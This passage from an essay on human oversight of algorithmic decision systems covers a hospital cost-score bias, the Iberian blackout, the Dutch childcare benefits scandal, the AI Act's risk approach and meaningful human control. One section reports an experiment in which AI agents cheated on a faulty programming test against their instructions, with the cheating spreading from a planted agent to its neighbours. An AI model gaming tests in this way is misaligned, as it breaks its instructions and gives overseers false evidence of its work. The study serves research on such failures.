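Errors that routine checks cannot detect take even longer to find. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) describes one in software that American hospitals and insurers used to select patients for extra care. The software predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Removing the disparity would have raised Black patients'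 share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Anyone who checked the predictions against actual costs would have found them accurate for both groups. The researchers found the error because they had records of both the scores and the patients' health, which outsiders rarely get. An organisation can therefore have excellent feedback on the variable it measures without noticing that it has diverged from the one it cares about.

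### Many hands and long supply chains

Even when someone notices a harm, it may be hard to tell which decision caused it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in 1980. He was writing about government, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Philosophers call the extreme case, in which nobody can fairly be held responsible, a responsibility gap.

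Software supply chains make effects harder to trace because they involve several organisations. A benefits agency might buy a scoring tool from one company, which runs it on another's servers and trains it on data from a third. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023), Cobbe, Veale and Singh point out that each participant tends to know its immediate suppliers and customers but little beyond them. Suppose the data company changes how it records addresses. The scoring company sees a small shift in its inputs, the agency sees a few more flags in one district, and a claimant there gets a letter. Each knows part of the causal chain, but contracts or trade secrets may prevent them from putting it together.

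The law tends to handle the resulting complaints one at a time. Koulu (2020), in *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, takes up legal scholar Karen Yeung's argument that the risks of algorithmic decisions are often collective and build up over time, so a legal system organised around individual rights has trouble even describing them. A judge can decide whether the agency treated one claimant lawfully, but a rise in flags across a district becomes visible only when someone compares the cases, and nobody has that job in an ordinary appeal.

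### Many institutions, one model

Shared models create another pattern that no single institution can see. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of creditworthy applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all five will refuse only one creditworthy applicant in 100,000 (0.1⁵). If they use the same score and cut-off, all five will refuse one in ten. Each lender's error rate is 10% in both cases, so a regulator who inspected the lenders separately would find no difference between a market where almost every creditworthy applicant can get a loan somewhere and one where a tenth of them can't get one at all.

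Kleinberg and Raghavan identified another drawback in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021), a mathematical study of firms that compete to hire from the same pool. An algorithm can be more accurate than each firm's own judgement, giving every firm a reason to adopt it, but if they all do, they can end up with worse employees on average. When firms judge candidates independently, one can hire a good candidate whom another has overlooked.

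Real lenders fall between the extremes because they combine a shared score with their own data and cut-offs. Finding out how close they are to the bad case requires following applicants from one lender to the next.

### Failures too fast to follow

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These technologies have complex interactions, so small faults combine in ways that designers did not foresee and operators can't understand at the time. They are also tightly coupled, which means that one event follows another quickly, with little slack and no good place to stop. Perrow thought that these two properties make opposite demands on control, because people on the spot need to use their judgement to deal with unforeseen combinations, but tight coupling requires fast, centralised responses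 that leave no room for it.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 had both properties. The ENTSO-E Expert Panel's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), written for the association of European grid operators, reconstructs it almost second by second. At 12:32:57, generators near Granada producing 355 megawatts disconnected. Nineteen seconds later, another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz, followed a second later by 928 megawatts across several provinces. The whole cascade took 24 seconds, and by its end at 12:33:21 the lines to France and Morocco had disconnected too.

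The problem was excessive voltage. Generators disconnect when the voltage is too high, but some of them had been helping to hold it down, so each disconnection raised the voltage further and caused more disconnections. The grid's automatic defences cut off some customers, as designed, but could not stop this kind of collapse. Spain also had equipment for lowering the voltage that operators switched on by hand. About 58% of that equipment's capacity was connected at 12:32. The operators had control over the equipment in Herman's sense, but the cascade was over before they could connect the rest.

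The panel found no single root cause. It also had to estimate how much power was lost from generators smaller than one megawatt, such as household solar panels, partly because nobody was measuring them all. Even with 49 members and a legal mandate, it published its final report nearly 11 months after the event.

The blackout fits Perrow's description better than his conclusion. It was Europe's most severe in more than 20 years, and ENTSO-E (2026) says that the technology to address its causes already exists. It recommends better monitoring and more data sharing between the companies involved. La Porte and Consolini argued in 1991, from studies of air traffic control and aircraft carriers, that organisations can run complex and tightly coupled systems with very few accidents by training constantly and letting authority shift to whoever has the relevant knowledge. But such organisations know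 at once when something has gone wrong, as people in Madrid did when the power failed. A faulty benefit score may do harm without any such signal.

### Behaviour that spreads between agents

When AI agents work together, a fault may lie in how they affect each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that each had one faulty test. Correct code failed the test, so an agent could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. In 12 networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One agent in each network was planted to cheat every time. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

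Testing these agents one at a time would have missed this, because the change was in what their neighbours had submitted. It is unclear how often this happens outside the laboratory. The network experiment used a single AI model and a planted cheater, and none of the 3,055 agents cheated when the same networks moved on to a second problem.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, several of these problems combined with a harsh law to harm tens of thousands of parents. The benefits department of the Dutch Tax Administration pays parents part of their childcare costs in advance and settles the exact amount later. If it decides that a parent was not entitled to the money, it demands repayment.

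According to a 2020 report by the Dutch Data Protection Authority, the department used a risk classification model to score applications automatically, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The authority found this unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the Tax Administration €2.75 million. Staff reviewed the high-scoring claims, but according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), they received no information about why the scores were high.

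But many families came under suspicion without the model. A team of officials investigated childcare agencies they suspected of organising fraud, and the department then stopped payments to the agencies' customers as a group. The National Ombudsman examined one such case in *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("Fair play, not power play", 2017). The department had stopped the benefits of 232 families who used the same childminding agency, and then took far too long to deal with their objections.

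Officials also read the law as all or nothing. Parents who could not account for even a small part of their costs had to repay the entire year's benefit, which could come to tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. In *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), a parliamentary committee concluded that the government, parliament and the administrative courts had all violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned in January 2021.

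The 232 families lost their payments in 2014. An official body first described the harm in public three years later, and parliament took more than six years to establish its extent. Part of the reason is that, as in the two-variable model, some of the effects were not visible to those making the decisions. The department could count the money it reclaimed, but the debts, lost jobs and broken marriages that followed did not appear in its accounts. Judges saw one family at a time, and each case looked like the correct application of a strict rule. Parents often could not find out what they had supposedly done wrong.

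But poor observability explains only part of the delay. In March 2017 the department's legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, wrote in a memo that it had wronged the families in the childminding case and should compensate them. Managers did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. From 2017 at the latest, people inside the department had enough information to act but lacked either the will or the authority, which better measurement would not have given them.

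### Do logs and explanations restore traceability?

One could object that computers are easier to trace than people. Computers can log every step, and software tools can estimate which inputs raised or lowered a score, while a human official's reasons may be impossible to recover.

This reply is partly right. The blackout panel could order events to the second because instruments had recorded them. The remedy for runaway policing works only if someone records how likely each patrol was. In the Dutch case, even a simple list of the model's indicators would have shown anyone who asked for it that the model used nationality. Manheim and Homewood count explanation tools among the things that make oversight of AI possible, and compare such aids to a speedometer, which is more accurate than a driver's own sense of speed.

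They also warn that checking logs for past errors helps only if the checkers can tell from the logs what happened. A benefits system's log records only what the system did, so it omits the frauds that nobody investigated and the families who stopped claiming. Similarly, an explanation of a score can show that an address raised it by ten points, but not whether the person living there was honest or what happened to them after the letter arrived.

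In the two-variable model, suppose the agency starts logging its flags in far more detail, with several new measurements of x₁. Each measurement adds a row such as [2 0] or [5 0] to the matrix. These rows are all multiples of [1 0], so the rank stays at 1, and the agency learns more about its flags but still nothing about deterrence. A single survey question about whether people have stopped claiming adds the row [0 1], which raises the rank to 2.

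In practice, people who have stopped claiming benefits are hard to survey. They are hard to find and may not want to explain themselves to the agency that frightened them off. To find them, the agency would have to link its files to tax, debt or health records, and so collect more data about people who had been trying to avoid its attention.

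## What does a risk-management view of oversight leave out?

A benefits agency that can't count the people it has frightened off has no figure for them in its risk assessment, which may then look good while the harm continues. This matters well beyond benefits, because the AI Act and much of the research on human oversight treat oversight as a way to manage risk. There are good reasons for this approach, and critics sometimes overstate what it misses.

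### Oversight as a safety layer

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight of AI as "a control and safety layer" inside a larger system of risk management, because human overseers can't deal with every risk. The paper's framework came out of a meeting at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in the summer of 2025, where researchers in computer science, psychology, law and other fields met to work out what oversight should involve.

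Their working definition treats human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and outputs, and intervene when their professional judgement, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. The oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

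Oversight must be "deliberate", so someone has to give overseers the job and train them for it. A colleague who happens to spot a mistake is not overseeing. The framework also covers people other than the one using the system. In the fraud-score example, a caseworker who clears a flag provides real-time oversight. An analyst who notices flags rising in one district and gets the developers to retrain the score provides systemic oversight, and a compliance officer who uses complaints to enforce the agency's legal duties provides compliance oversight. When Gaube and colleagues applied the framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that neither would take responsibility.

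The AI Act has a similar aim. Article 14 directs oversight particularly at the risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those for data, testing and design.

### The case for the risk view

This definition is useful because oversight can fail to meet it. Caseworkers who approve every flag achieve nothing by this definition, because they clear none of the honest claimants, even though an agency that valued human presence for its own sake would have no reason to be dissatisfied with them.

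Risk management also helps people set priorities. Suppose the caseworkers have 2,000 hours to review 5,000 flags, or 24 minutes each, and that 1,000 of the flagged claimants have no other income. The agency could spend an hour on each of those 1,000 and 15 minutes on each of the rest. The total would still be 2,000 hours, but more of them would go to the cases where a mistake would do the most damage.

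Outsiders can audit the results, too. In *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024) criticise the approach but accept that numerical targets would make it easier to inspect systems, certify them and compare alternative designs. They also explain that regulators need to act before harm occurs because people can rarely tell that an algorithm has discriminated against them, so a law that relies on their complaints may never help them.

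Risk management can also cover more than accidents and injuries. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA, 2025) warns that AI can profoundly affect rights when it helps to decide who receives public benefits or asylum. Assessors can count discrimination or the loss of a fair hearing as harms, just as they count a wrong diagnosis.

Better risk management could address much of the concern about unforeseen harms and about small harms to many people. It does less to address three other objections: that rights limit what an agency may trade away, that someone needs the authority to accept the remaining risk, and that an accurate decision can still be illegitimate.

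### Autonomy and the AI Act

Many scholars give oversight a different purpose. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) report in *Better together?* that the specialist literature often connects it with human autonomy, meaning people's right to determine their own lives. The European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines did the same. Article 14 does not mention autonomy as an aim, although the Act's preamble mentions it in a summary of those guidelines.

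The gap is partly one of wording, since several fundamental rights protect autonomy. But a system that never makes a mistake might still need overseers to keep people in charge of their own affairs, even though it wouldn't need them to reduce risk.

It also matters whose autonomy oversight is supposed to protect. An official who can overrule a claimant's fraud score has more freedom than one who can't, but the claimant may have no more say than before. To gain more say, the claimant would need a way to influence the official.

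Corrêa and colleagues identify three further aims in the literature: preventing discrimination, making someone accountable and bringing empathy into decisions. They conclude that the Act only partly supports these aims. For example, it leaves the provider to design much of the oversight, though the provider may know little about where the system will operate, and it does not guarantee overseers enough time.

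Mantelero (2025), in *The AI Act*, explains the Act's focus on risk as a political compromise. Mantelero argues that lawmakers in the early Industrial Revolution tolerated exploding steam engines and imposed stricter liability only once safety measures had become cheaper. The EU has few strong AI companies, so it wanted rules that would let the industry grow while remaining minimally consistent with fundamental rights. Mantelero wrote most of this in 2023 about drafts of the Act, but concludes in a later epilogue that the final text did not resolve the main problems. If this account is right, the wording of Article 14 reflects what the EU could agree on, so it is poor evidence about what oversight is for.

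### Harms that nobody listed

The Act requires providers to identify "known and reasonably foreseeable" risks, but some of the worst harms from technology were neither. In *Technologies of Humility*, Jasanoff (2003) points to the Chernobyl accident, blood supplies contaminated with the AIDS virus, mad cow disease and the hole in the ozone layer as signs that societies had overestimated their ability to predict and control what they built.

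Jasanoff's conclusion is that experts cannot settle questions about risk by calculating probabilities. Governments also need "technologies of humility", which are methods and institutional habits for dealing with "the unknown, the uncertain, the ambiguous, and the uncontrollable". These have four focal points, which Jasanoff calls framing, vulnerability, distribution and learning. A benefits agency could turn them into questions about its fraud score:

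- **Framing:** Is the problem really fraud, or do people make mistakes because the form is confusing?
- **Vulnerability:** Who would suffer most if a payment stopped for a month?
- **Distribution:** Who benefits from the savings, and who has to answer the investigators' letters?
- **Learning:** How would the agency find out that it had been wrong?

A risk manager could reply that good risk management already includes most of this. ISO's guidelines call for continuous monitoring and review, and the Act requires providers to keep collecting evidence after a system goes on sale. Some safeguards also work without a list of hazards. A power grid's reserve capacity helps when a power station fails, whether the cause is a storm, a software fault or something nobody has thought of. Gaube and colleagues let overseers act on professional judgement, so a caseworker can act on a problem before it appears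 in the risk register.

This reply is good but incomplete. An agency can't decide which claims to review first through humility alone, and the four questions are easy to add to an ordinary risk assessment. But monitoring reveals an unforeseen harm only if the harm affects something the agency measures. Gaube and colleagues similarly list the availability of information as a precondition of successful monitoring.

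Jasanoff also wants governments to examine a technology's aims as well as its consequences. Someone asked to reduce the risks of a fraud score will usually assume that the agency should have one.

### Small harms to many people

Suppose the agency adds a ten-minute questionnaire to every claim to improve its fraud score. The 99,000 honest claimants would together spend 16,500 hours on it, or about ten years of full-time work. An assessor who rates severity case by case would probably leave this time out of the assessment, because ten extra minutes is not a serious harm to any one claimant.

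Orwat and colleagues raise the same problem about errors. A biased official affects only the people they deal with, but a small bias in a widely used system can affect a large part of the population. The problem is worse when people have no alternative, as with public services or a market that a few companies dominate.

Risk management can account for this by multiplying a small harm by the number of people it affects. Systemic oversight, as Gaube and colleagues use the term, is supposed to examine such combined harms. The mistake in the questionnaire example was to consider only the individual case.

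However, a total can hide who bears the harm. If the agency's 4,400 wrongful flags fall evenly, each honest claimant has a 4.4% chance of getting one. Now suppose that half of them fall on the 10,000 honest claimants in one district:

| | Honest claimants | Wrongful flags | Chance of a wrongful flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One district** | 10,000 | 2,200 | 22% |
| **Everywhere else** | 89,000 | 2,200 | 2.5% |
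| **Total** | 99,000 | 4,400 | 4.4% |

The total is unchanged, but people in that district are nearly nine times as likely to come under suspicion. An analyst who compares districts will see this immediately, but may miss it if they compare only men with women, or young people with old. A risk assessment can therefore include distribution, but someone has to choose which groups to compare first.

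Some collective harms are also more than the sum of individual harms. Orwat and colleagues mention people who withdraw from digital services because they don't know how companies and agencies will use their data, which can weaken political debate. They criticise the Act for ignoring such chilling effects and how risks and benefits are distributed across society. A broader risk assessment could include both, although estimates of the chilling effects would be rough.

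### Rights as limits

A risk manager can compare designs for the fraud score by adding up the harm from undetected fraud and the harm to honest claimants, then choosing the design with the smallest total. A design that greatly harms a few honest claimants can still have the smallest total if it prevents enough fraud.

Rights instead limit which designs the agency may choose from. If one design uses claimants' nationality in a way that unlawfully discriminates, a rule based on rights excludes it, however much it would save. The agency then looks for the design with the smallest total among the remaining ones.

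Orwat and colleagues make a related distinction between risk-based regulation, in which duties become heavier as the risk increases, and rights-based regulation, which gives people the same protections whatever the level of risk. They say the Commission considered a rights-based approach for AI and thought it would enforce existing rights law more effectively, but rejected it because of the cost to companies and administrators.

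In practice, laws combine risk management with general principles and bans. Mantelero contrasts the AI Act with the GDPR, which has general principles such as collecting no more personal data than necessary. But the GDPR also requires impact assessments for risky uses of data. Mantelero reads the GDPR as keeping uses that remain high-risk after assessment off the market, although it actually requires organisations to consult the regulator before going ahead. The AI Act bans some practices outright, including certain kinds of social scoring.

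Defenders of risk management can point out that it also allows for limits. An organisation sets its criteria at the start, and these can rule out discrimination under any circumstances. Also, most rights are not absolute. EU law allows governments to limit many of them if the limit has a legal basis, is necessary and proportionate, and leaves the essence of the right intact. Orwat and colleagues accept that rights can be limited, with exceptions such as human dignity.

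Rights can sometimes be balanced against other interests, but a test of necessity requires an agency to answer questions that a risk assessment does not. An agency assessing risk may approve the fraud score because few errors remain. To show necessity, it must also consider whether something less intrusive would work, such as a clearer form that prevents honest mistakes.

Orwat and colleagues go further and argue that accepting a risk to the rights of some percentage of people means denying them equal moral worth. This seems too strong, because every court system convicts some innocent people, and a rule against all foreseeable errors would forbid human judges as well as computers. But an agency that accepts an error rate in advance still has obligations to the people it wrongs. Each of the 4,400 wrongly flagged claimants is entitled to a correction, even if the agency's error rate is exactly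 what it planned.

### Who accepts the remaining risk?

Suppose the agency raises the level of suspicion at which the computer flags a claim. The computer would then flag 2,000 claims instead of 5,000 and find 400 frauds instead of 600. Wrongly flagged claimants would fall from 4,400 to 1,600. The agency would spare 2,800 honest people and miss 200 more frauds, which is 14 people spared for each additional fraud missed. Risk analysis can calculate this ratio, but it can't determine whether catching one more fraud justifies wrongly flagging 14 people.

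Regulators of pollution or workplace chemicals can draw on evidence about how much harm each dose causes. Orwat and colleagues observe that research can show what causes discrimination but not how much of it to accept. Under Article 9 of the AI Act, providers must reduce risks as far as technically feasible and judge the remaining risk acceptable, but the Act does not set an acceptable level. Much of this decision therefore falls to private companies, and to standards bodies with little experience of fundamental rights.

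Orwat and colleagues object that these are decisions for legislatures and courts. Before allowing a limit on a right, a court normally asks whether the limit serves the public interest, whereas a company may weigh the right against its own profits. The Act requires providers to tell deployers about the remaining risks, but the people affected may never hear about them.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe’s Proposed AI Act*, give the best defence of considering cost in such decisions. They examine an early draft of the Act that required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", a phrase borrowed from the rules for medical devices. In 2010 the Commission had objected to a medical standard that let manufacturers consider cost. After the standard changed, the organisations that certify devices complained that they didn't know when a manufacturer had reduced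 risk enough. Some consultants told manufacturers to put their economic analysis in a separate document.

A rule that ignored cost encouraged companies to hide their reasoning. Fraser and Bello y Villarino therefore prefer a standard of reasonableness, under which providers openly weigh the benefits of further precautions against the burden of taking them. But they concede that these judgements unavoidably involve values, and that regulators and affected people need to take part in them.

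The final Act provides for less participation than the European Parliament wanted. According to Mantelero, the Parliament's text would have required many deployers of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights and, as far as possible, to involve representatives of the people affected. The final version requires the assessment mainly from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It exempts deployers of systems that manage critical infrastructure, such as power grids, although the providers of those systems still have their own duties.

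A rights-based approach would also need someone to decide. Courts can, but only after a person sues, and it may take years of judgments to produce a general rule. Mantelero proposes that a public supervisory body set the method for assessing effects on rights, and that standards bodies deal only with technical safety and security. Orwat and colleagues want legislatures to make the most important choices.

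Risk management can work under limits that a public authority sets. The European rules for power grids already allow a fixed number of minutes a year outside the standard frequency range, and engineers decide how to stay within that limit. A legislature could limit the share of honest claimants that a fraud score may flag, and let the agency decide how best to meet that limit. The objection is then to letting those who profit from a risk decide how much of it others must bear, and no longer to risk management itself.

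### Accurate but illegitimate decisions

Suppose an agency uses a fraud score that flags all 1,000 fraudulent claims and no others. The agency stops the payments and tells the claimants only that a computer identified them, without giving reasons or hearing their side. Every decision is correct, so a risk assessment that counted only wrong decisions would show no risk to reduce.

Orwat and colleagues argue that scoring people can violate human dignity because it treats them as members of statistical groups and ignores their particular circumstances. They want a human overseer not only to check that the technology works, but also to consider further information about the person and explain the decision. They add that the use of an algorithm may itself be the problem, which statistical tests of fairness don't address.

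Corrêa and colleagues illustrate the value of empathy with a teacher whose student keeps getting poor marks. The teacher talks to the student and learns about an undiagnosed learning disability, or siblings who need care at home. The marks were accurate, but the teacher now has reason to extend a deadline or arrange tutoring. For whole systems, Mantelero argues that a society should ask whether it wants an AI application at all before asking how to make it less risky.

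Defenders of the risk-management view can count the missing explanation as a harm to a person's rights, and the resulting loss of trust as a harm to the agency. They can also point out that ISO's guidelines list abandoning a project among the ways to treat a risk. Human involvement doesn't guarantee legitimacy. An official may be prejudiced or give false reasons, and empathy may favour claimants who remind the official of a friend. A consistent computer could treat people more fairly than such an official.

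These answers show that a risk assessment can include legitimacy, but not that legitimacy matters because it reduces risk. The imaginary agency makes no errors, so an explanation would not prevent any. If explanations are valuable only for catching mistakes, the agency can do without them. People who think a public authority owes its citizens reasons will disagree, and more evidence about the score's accuracy would not settle the disagreement.

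## What does human control mean in ethics?

An agency that owes claimants reasons needs someone who can give those reasons and will answer for them if they are bad. Most philosophers who write about control over technology start from this need and ask whom we can fairly hold responsible for what a machine does, and what kind of control that person must have had.

### Responsibility gaps

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that no one can be held responsible for what some machines do. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer specifies what it will do in normal use, and anyone who operates it takes over control and responsibility. For example, people who burn down their house with a candle are responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

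This arrangement breaks down when a machine keeps learning after it is sold. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so the executive misses an important meeting. The passengers did nothing wrong. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because the lift had changed its own settings since the sale. Better engineering could not have prevented every such mistake either, because the lift learns by trial and error. Matthias concludes that society must either give up these machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap".

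The argument applies less directly to a fraud score that changes only when the agency retrains it, because the agency can test each version before using it. Also, the fact that nobody could predict an outcome is not enough to show that nobody is responsible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a manager who puts a car on the road knowing that its behaviour is unpredictable is responsible for that decision.

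That leaves the cases where using the machine was reasonable and it did harm anyway. Simpson and Müller argued in 2016 that society already accepts such cases, as when a bridge collapses although everyone took proper care, and nobody is to blame. They would accept the same for machines if the risk is as low as technology allows and no one bears an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what proper care means for a bridge, but people disagree about what it means for AI. They also don't want engineers to settle that question alone. Courts used to rely on doctors' opinions to decide whether another doctor had been negligent. They have become more sceptical because a profession's view of reasonable care can favour the profession.

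Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's main contribution is to divide the gap into four. Applied to the invented fraud score, they look like this:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Culpability** | Someone whom others can fairly blame | A family wrongly loses its income, though everyone involved acted reasonably on what they knew |
| **Moral accountability** | Someone who can explain their own part to others | A caseworker can't tell a claimant why the claim looked suspicious |
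| **Public accountability** | An official who can explain the decision to a public body | Members of parliament ask how the score works, and the supplier calls it a trade secret |
| **Active responsibility** | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to do it | The engineers aim for accuracy and regard wrongful flags as the agency's business |

Only some of these gaps involve machine learning. Large bureaucracies produced such gaps long before computers, through the problem of many hands. A remedy for one gap may do nothing for the others. Software that explains the score could help the caseworker talk to the claimant, but it would not make the engineers care about wrongful flags. A compensation fund would pay the family without establishing who should have acted differently, and a company that can easily afford to pay has little reason to change. Matthias seems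 to have reached a similar view, since he told The Irish Times in 2023 that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

Some philosophers, including Nyholm and Lang, propose that people in healthcare voluntarily take on some responsibility for harms they are not to blame for. The head of the benefits agency could do the same by apologising to the family, restoring the money and explaining publicly what went wrong. This would greatly improve public accountability, but it wouldn't fill the culpability gap, because the head of the agency would still not be at fault.

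*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the concept of a responsibility gap defective and replaces it with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The general distinction between knowledge and control helps in choosing a remedy. If someone at an agency made a reckless decision but nobody can find out who, the agency needs better records. If the person in charge had no power to prevent the harm, better records will only document that lack of control.

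### Meaningful human control

The most developed proposal for avoiding responsibility gaps is "meaningful human control". *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) reports that the British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase to prominence from 2013, in the debate on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Many governments preferred it to a ban because it was easy to understand, allowed some automation, and did not require them to define "autonomy". The phrase also did not specify what made control meaningful, although most people agreed that pressing a button whenever a computer recommends it was not enough.

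Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, based their answer on the philosophy of free will. Fischer and Ravizza argued in 1998 that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see a person in the street who needs help and know they should go out, but be unable to leave the house. Their way of deciding doesn't respond to a reason they accept, so we don't blame them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat people and machines together as one way of deciding, and turn the two requirements into conditions called tracking and tracing.

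### Tracking

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain this with conditionals borrowed from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For the fraud score, they would be:

- If this claim were honest, the system would not treat it as fraudulent.
- If this claim were fraudulent, the system would treat it as fraudulent.

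The score does neither perfectly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't demand perfection, but they leave open how reliable a system has to be for a given purpose.

A good error rate isn't enough either, because the conditionals also cover circumstances that haven't arisen yet. The two authors give the example of software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well only because most of the wolves had been photographed in snow, and it would have called a husky in snow a wolf. Similarly, suppose fraudulent claims have tended to arrive late, and the score relies on lateness. It may perform well for years, then flag thousands of honest people who file late because the agency's website failed for a week.

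The system must also respond when people's reasons change. If parliament decides that small mistakes on the form no longer count as fraud, the system should stop flagging people for them. If the agency keeps using the old score, the system no longer meets the tracking condition, even if the score is just as accurate by the old definition.

Tracking doesn't require a person in the loop. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists could remain under meaningful human control if it had its own lane. The people who planned the lane would have acted on the relevant reason in advance. On a power grid, automatic controllers respond to a falling frequency as the operators would want, without anyone approving each correction. In the benefits agency, lawmakers might decide that claimants with no other income must keep their payments until someone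 has heard their side. Programmers could then make a flag on these claimants open a file but never stop their payments. The system would follow the lawmakers' reason in every case, and putting a caseworker in the loop to approve every flag would add nothing to tracking.

It is harder to show that a data-driven infrastructure meets the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want systems to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive. But the agency doesn't count the honest people who stop claiming, so nobody can show that the fraud score responds to its effect on them.

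Tracking also doesn't make a system good. The definition requires the reasons to be human and relevant, but doesn't settle whose reasons count. The paper's example is a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war in order to gain an advantage. The attack is a crime, but it is under meaningful human control, which is why we can blame the commander. By the same logic, an agency that deliberately used its fraud score to scare people away from benefits would be in control of the score.

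### Tracing

Tracing extends a familiar idea about blame. Drunk drivers may be in no state to avoid an accident, but they are responsible because they chose to drink when they knew they would drive. For a machine, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require at least one person, among those who design or use it, who meets both of these requirements:

- They understand what the system can do and what effects its use may have, or are in a position to.
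- They understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects, or are in a position to.

The same person must meet both requirements. Suppose an engineer at the supplier knows that 88% of flags fall on honest people, but assumes that the agency will clear them. The caseworker expects to answer for each decision, but believes that a flag is almost proof of fraud. Each meets only one requirement, which leaves a responsibility gap although no one meant any harm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same pattern among programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate it. In the fraud case, which is simple, the agency could easily close the gap by telling the caseworker about the 88% and allowing enough time to act on it.

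The caseworker also has some duty to find out. Van den Hoven had earlier argued that before pilots depend on a cockpit system, they should check whether it will let them do what they ought to do. A new caseworker could ask what evidence they will see, whether they may overrule the score and how often flags are wrong. Designers have a duty to make such questions answerable. If the caseworker asks and nobody can answer, responsibility moves to the managers and the supplier.

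Tracing weakens as systems grow, because fewer people can understand their effects. A credit agency's analysts understand the scoring formula and each lender understands its own cut-off, but perhaps nobody understands what happens to an applicant whom five lenders refuse because of the same score. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give no measure of how much understanding is enough. Hardly any large infrastructure is under meaningful human control if the tracing condition is read strictly, while a director who has read a two-page summary would satisfy a loose reading.

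A reasonable middle position is that someone must know the system's limits well enough to decide where not to use it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci come close to this when they say that a commander with enough knowledge and training can be culpable for using a weapon known to be unpredictable. Someone has to know which of the system's effects are unknown and have the authority to restrict its use for that reason, but nobody has to understand every part.

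### What such control is for

The usual purpose given for meaningful human control is to avoid responsibility gaps (Veluwenkamp, 2022, *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*). Abbink and colleagues find two ideals in the term: that individuals keep moral control and responsibility within a complex system, and that society keeps some control over how technology develops. The philosopher Jovana Davidovic objected in 2023 that people who call for meaningful human control often don't say what they want it for, which they need to do before anyone can design institutions to provide it.

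In a 2024 chapter, Linda Eggert raised three problems with the popular notion of meaningful human control. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) lists them as compliance, dignity and responsibility. They match three long-standing objections to autonomous weapons that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out: that machines can't make the distinctions the laws of war require, that it is wrong in principle to let a machine decide who lives and dies, and that there may be nobody to hold responsible for a war crime. Wilson and colleagues see the same problems in healthcare and finance.

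The three problems with the fraud score need different solutions. Compliance requires the agency to treat claimants lawfully. Testing the software might achieve this better than a caseworker would, and if the software made fewer unlawful decisions than people do, compliance would be a reason to remove the caseworker. Dignity may require a person to consider each claimant's circumstances, even if this doesn't improve any decisions. Responsibility requires someone with knowledge and authority, who is more likely to be a manager than a caseworker and doesn't need to see individual claims. An agency that just adds a reviewer "for human control" may solve none of these problems.

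### Oversight and autonomy

The European Commission's expert group gave oversight another purpose in its 2019 guidelines, which Koulu quotes in *Human Control over Automation*. Under the principle of respect for human autonomy, people who interact with AI must be able to keep "full and effective self-determination over themselves" and take part in democracy. AI systems should not unjustifiably coerce, deceive, manipulate or "herd" people, but should strengthen their abilities and leave them meaningful choices. The group concluded that this requires human oversight. It also proposed that, other things being equal, the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

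The principle fits a recommendation feed or a chatbot well because the user's own autonomy is at stake. With a fraud score, the user is a caseworker but the autonomy at stake is the claimant's, and the claimant may not even know the score exists, so the principle fits badly.

Autonomy in this sense also differs from meaningful human control. A system can track the lawmakers' reasons, and a manager can answer for it, while the claimants it scores have no influence over what happens to them. To protect their autonomy, the agency would have to tell them about the score and let them correct their data or dispute the result.

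### Koulu's critique

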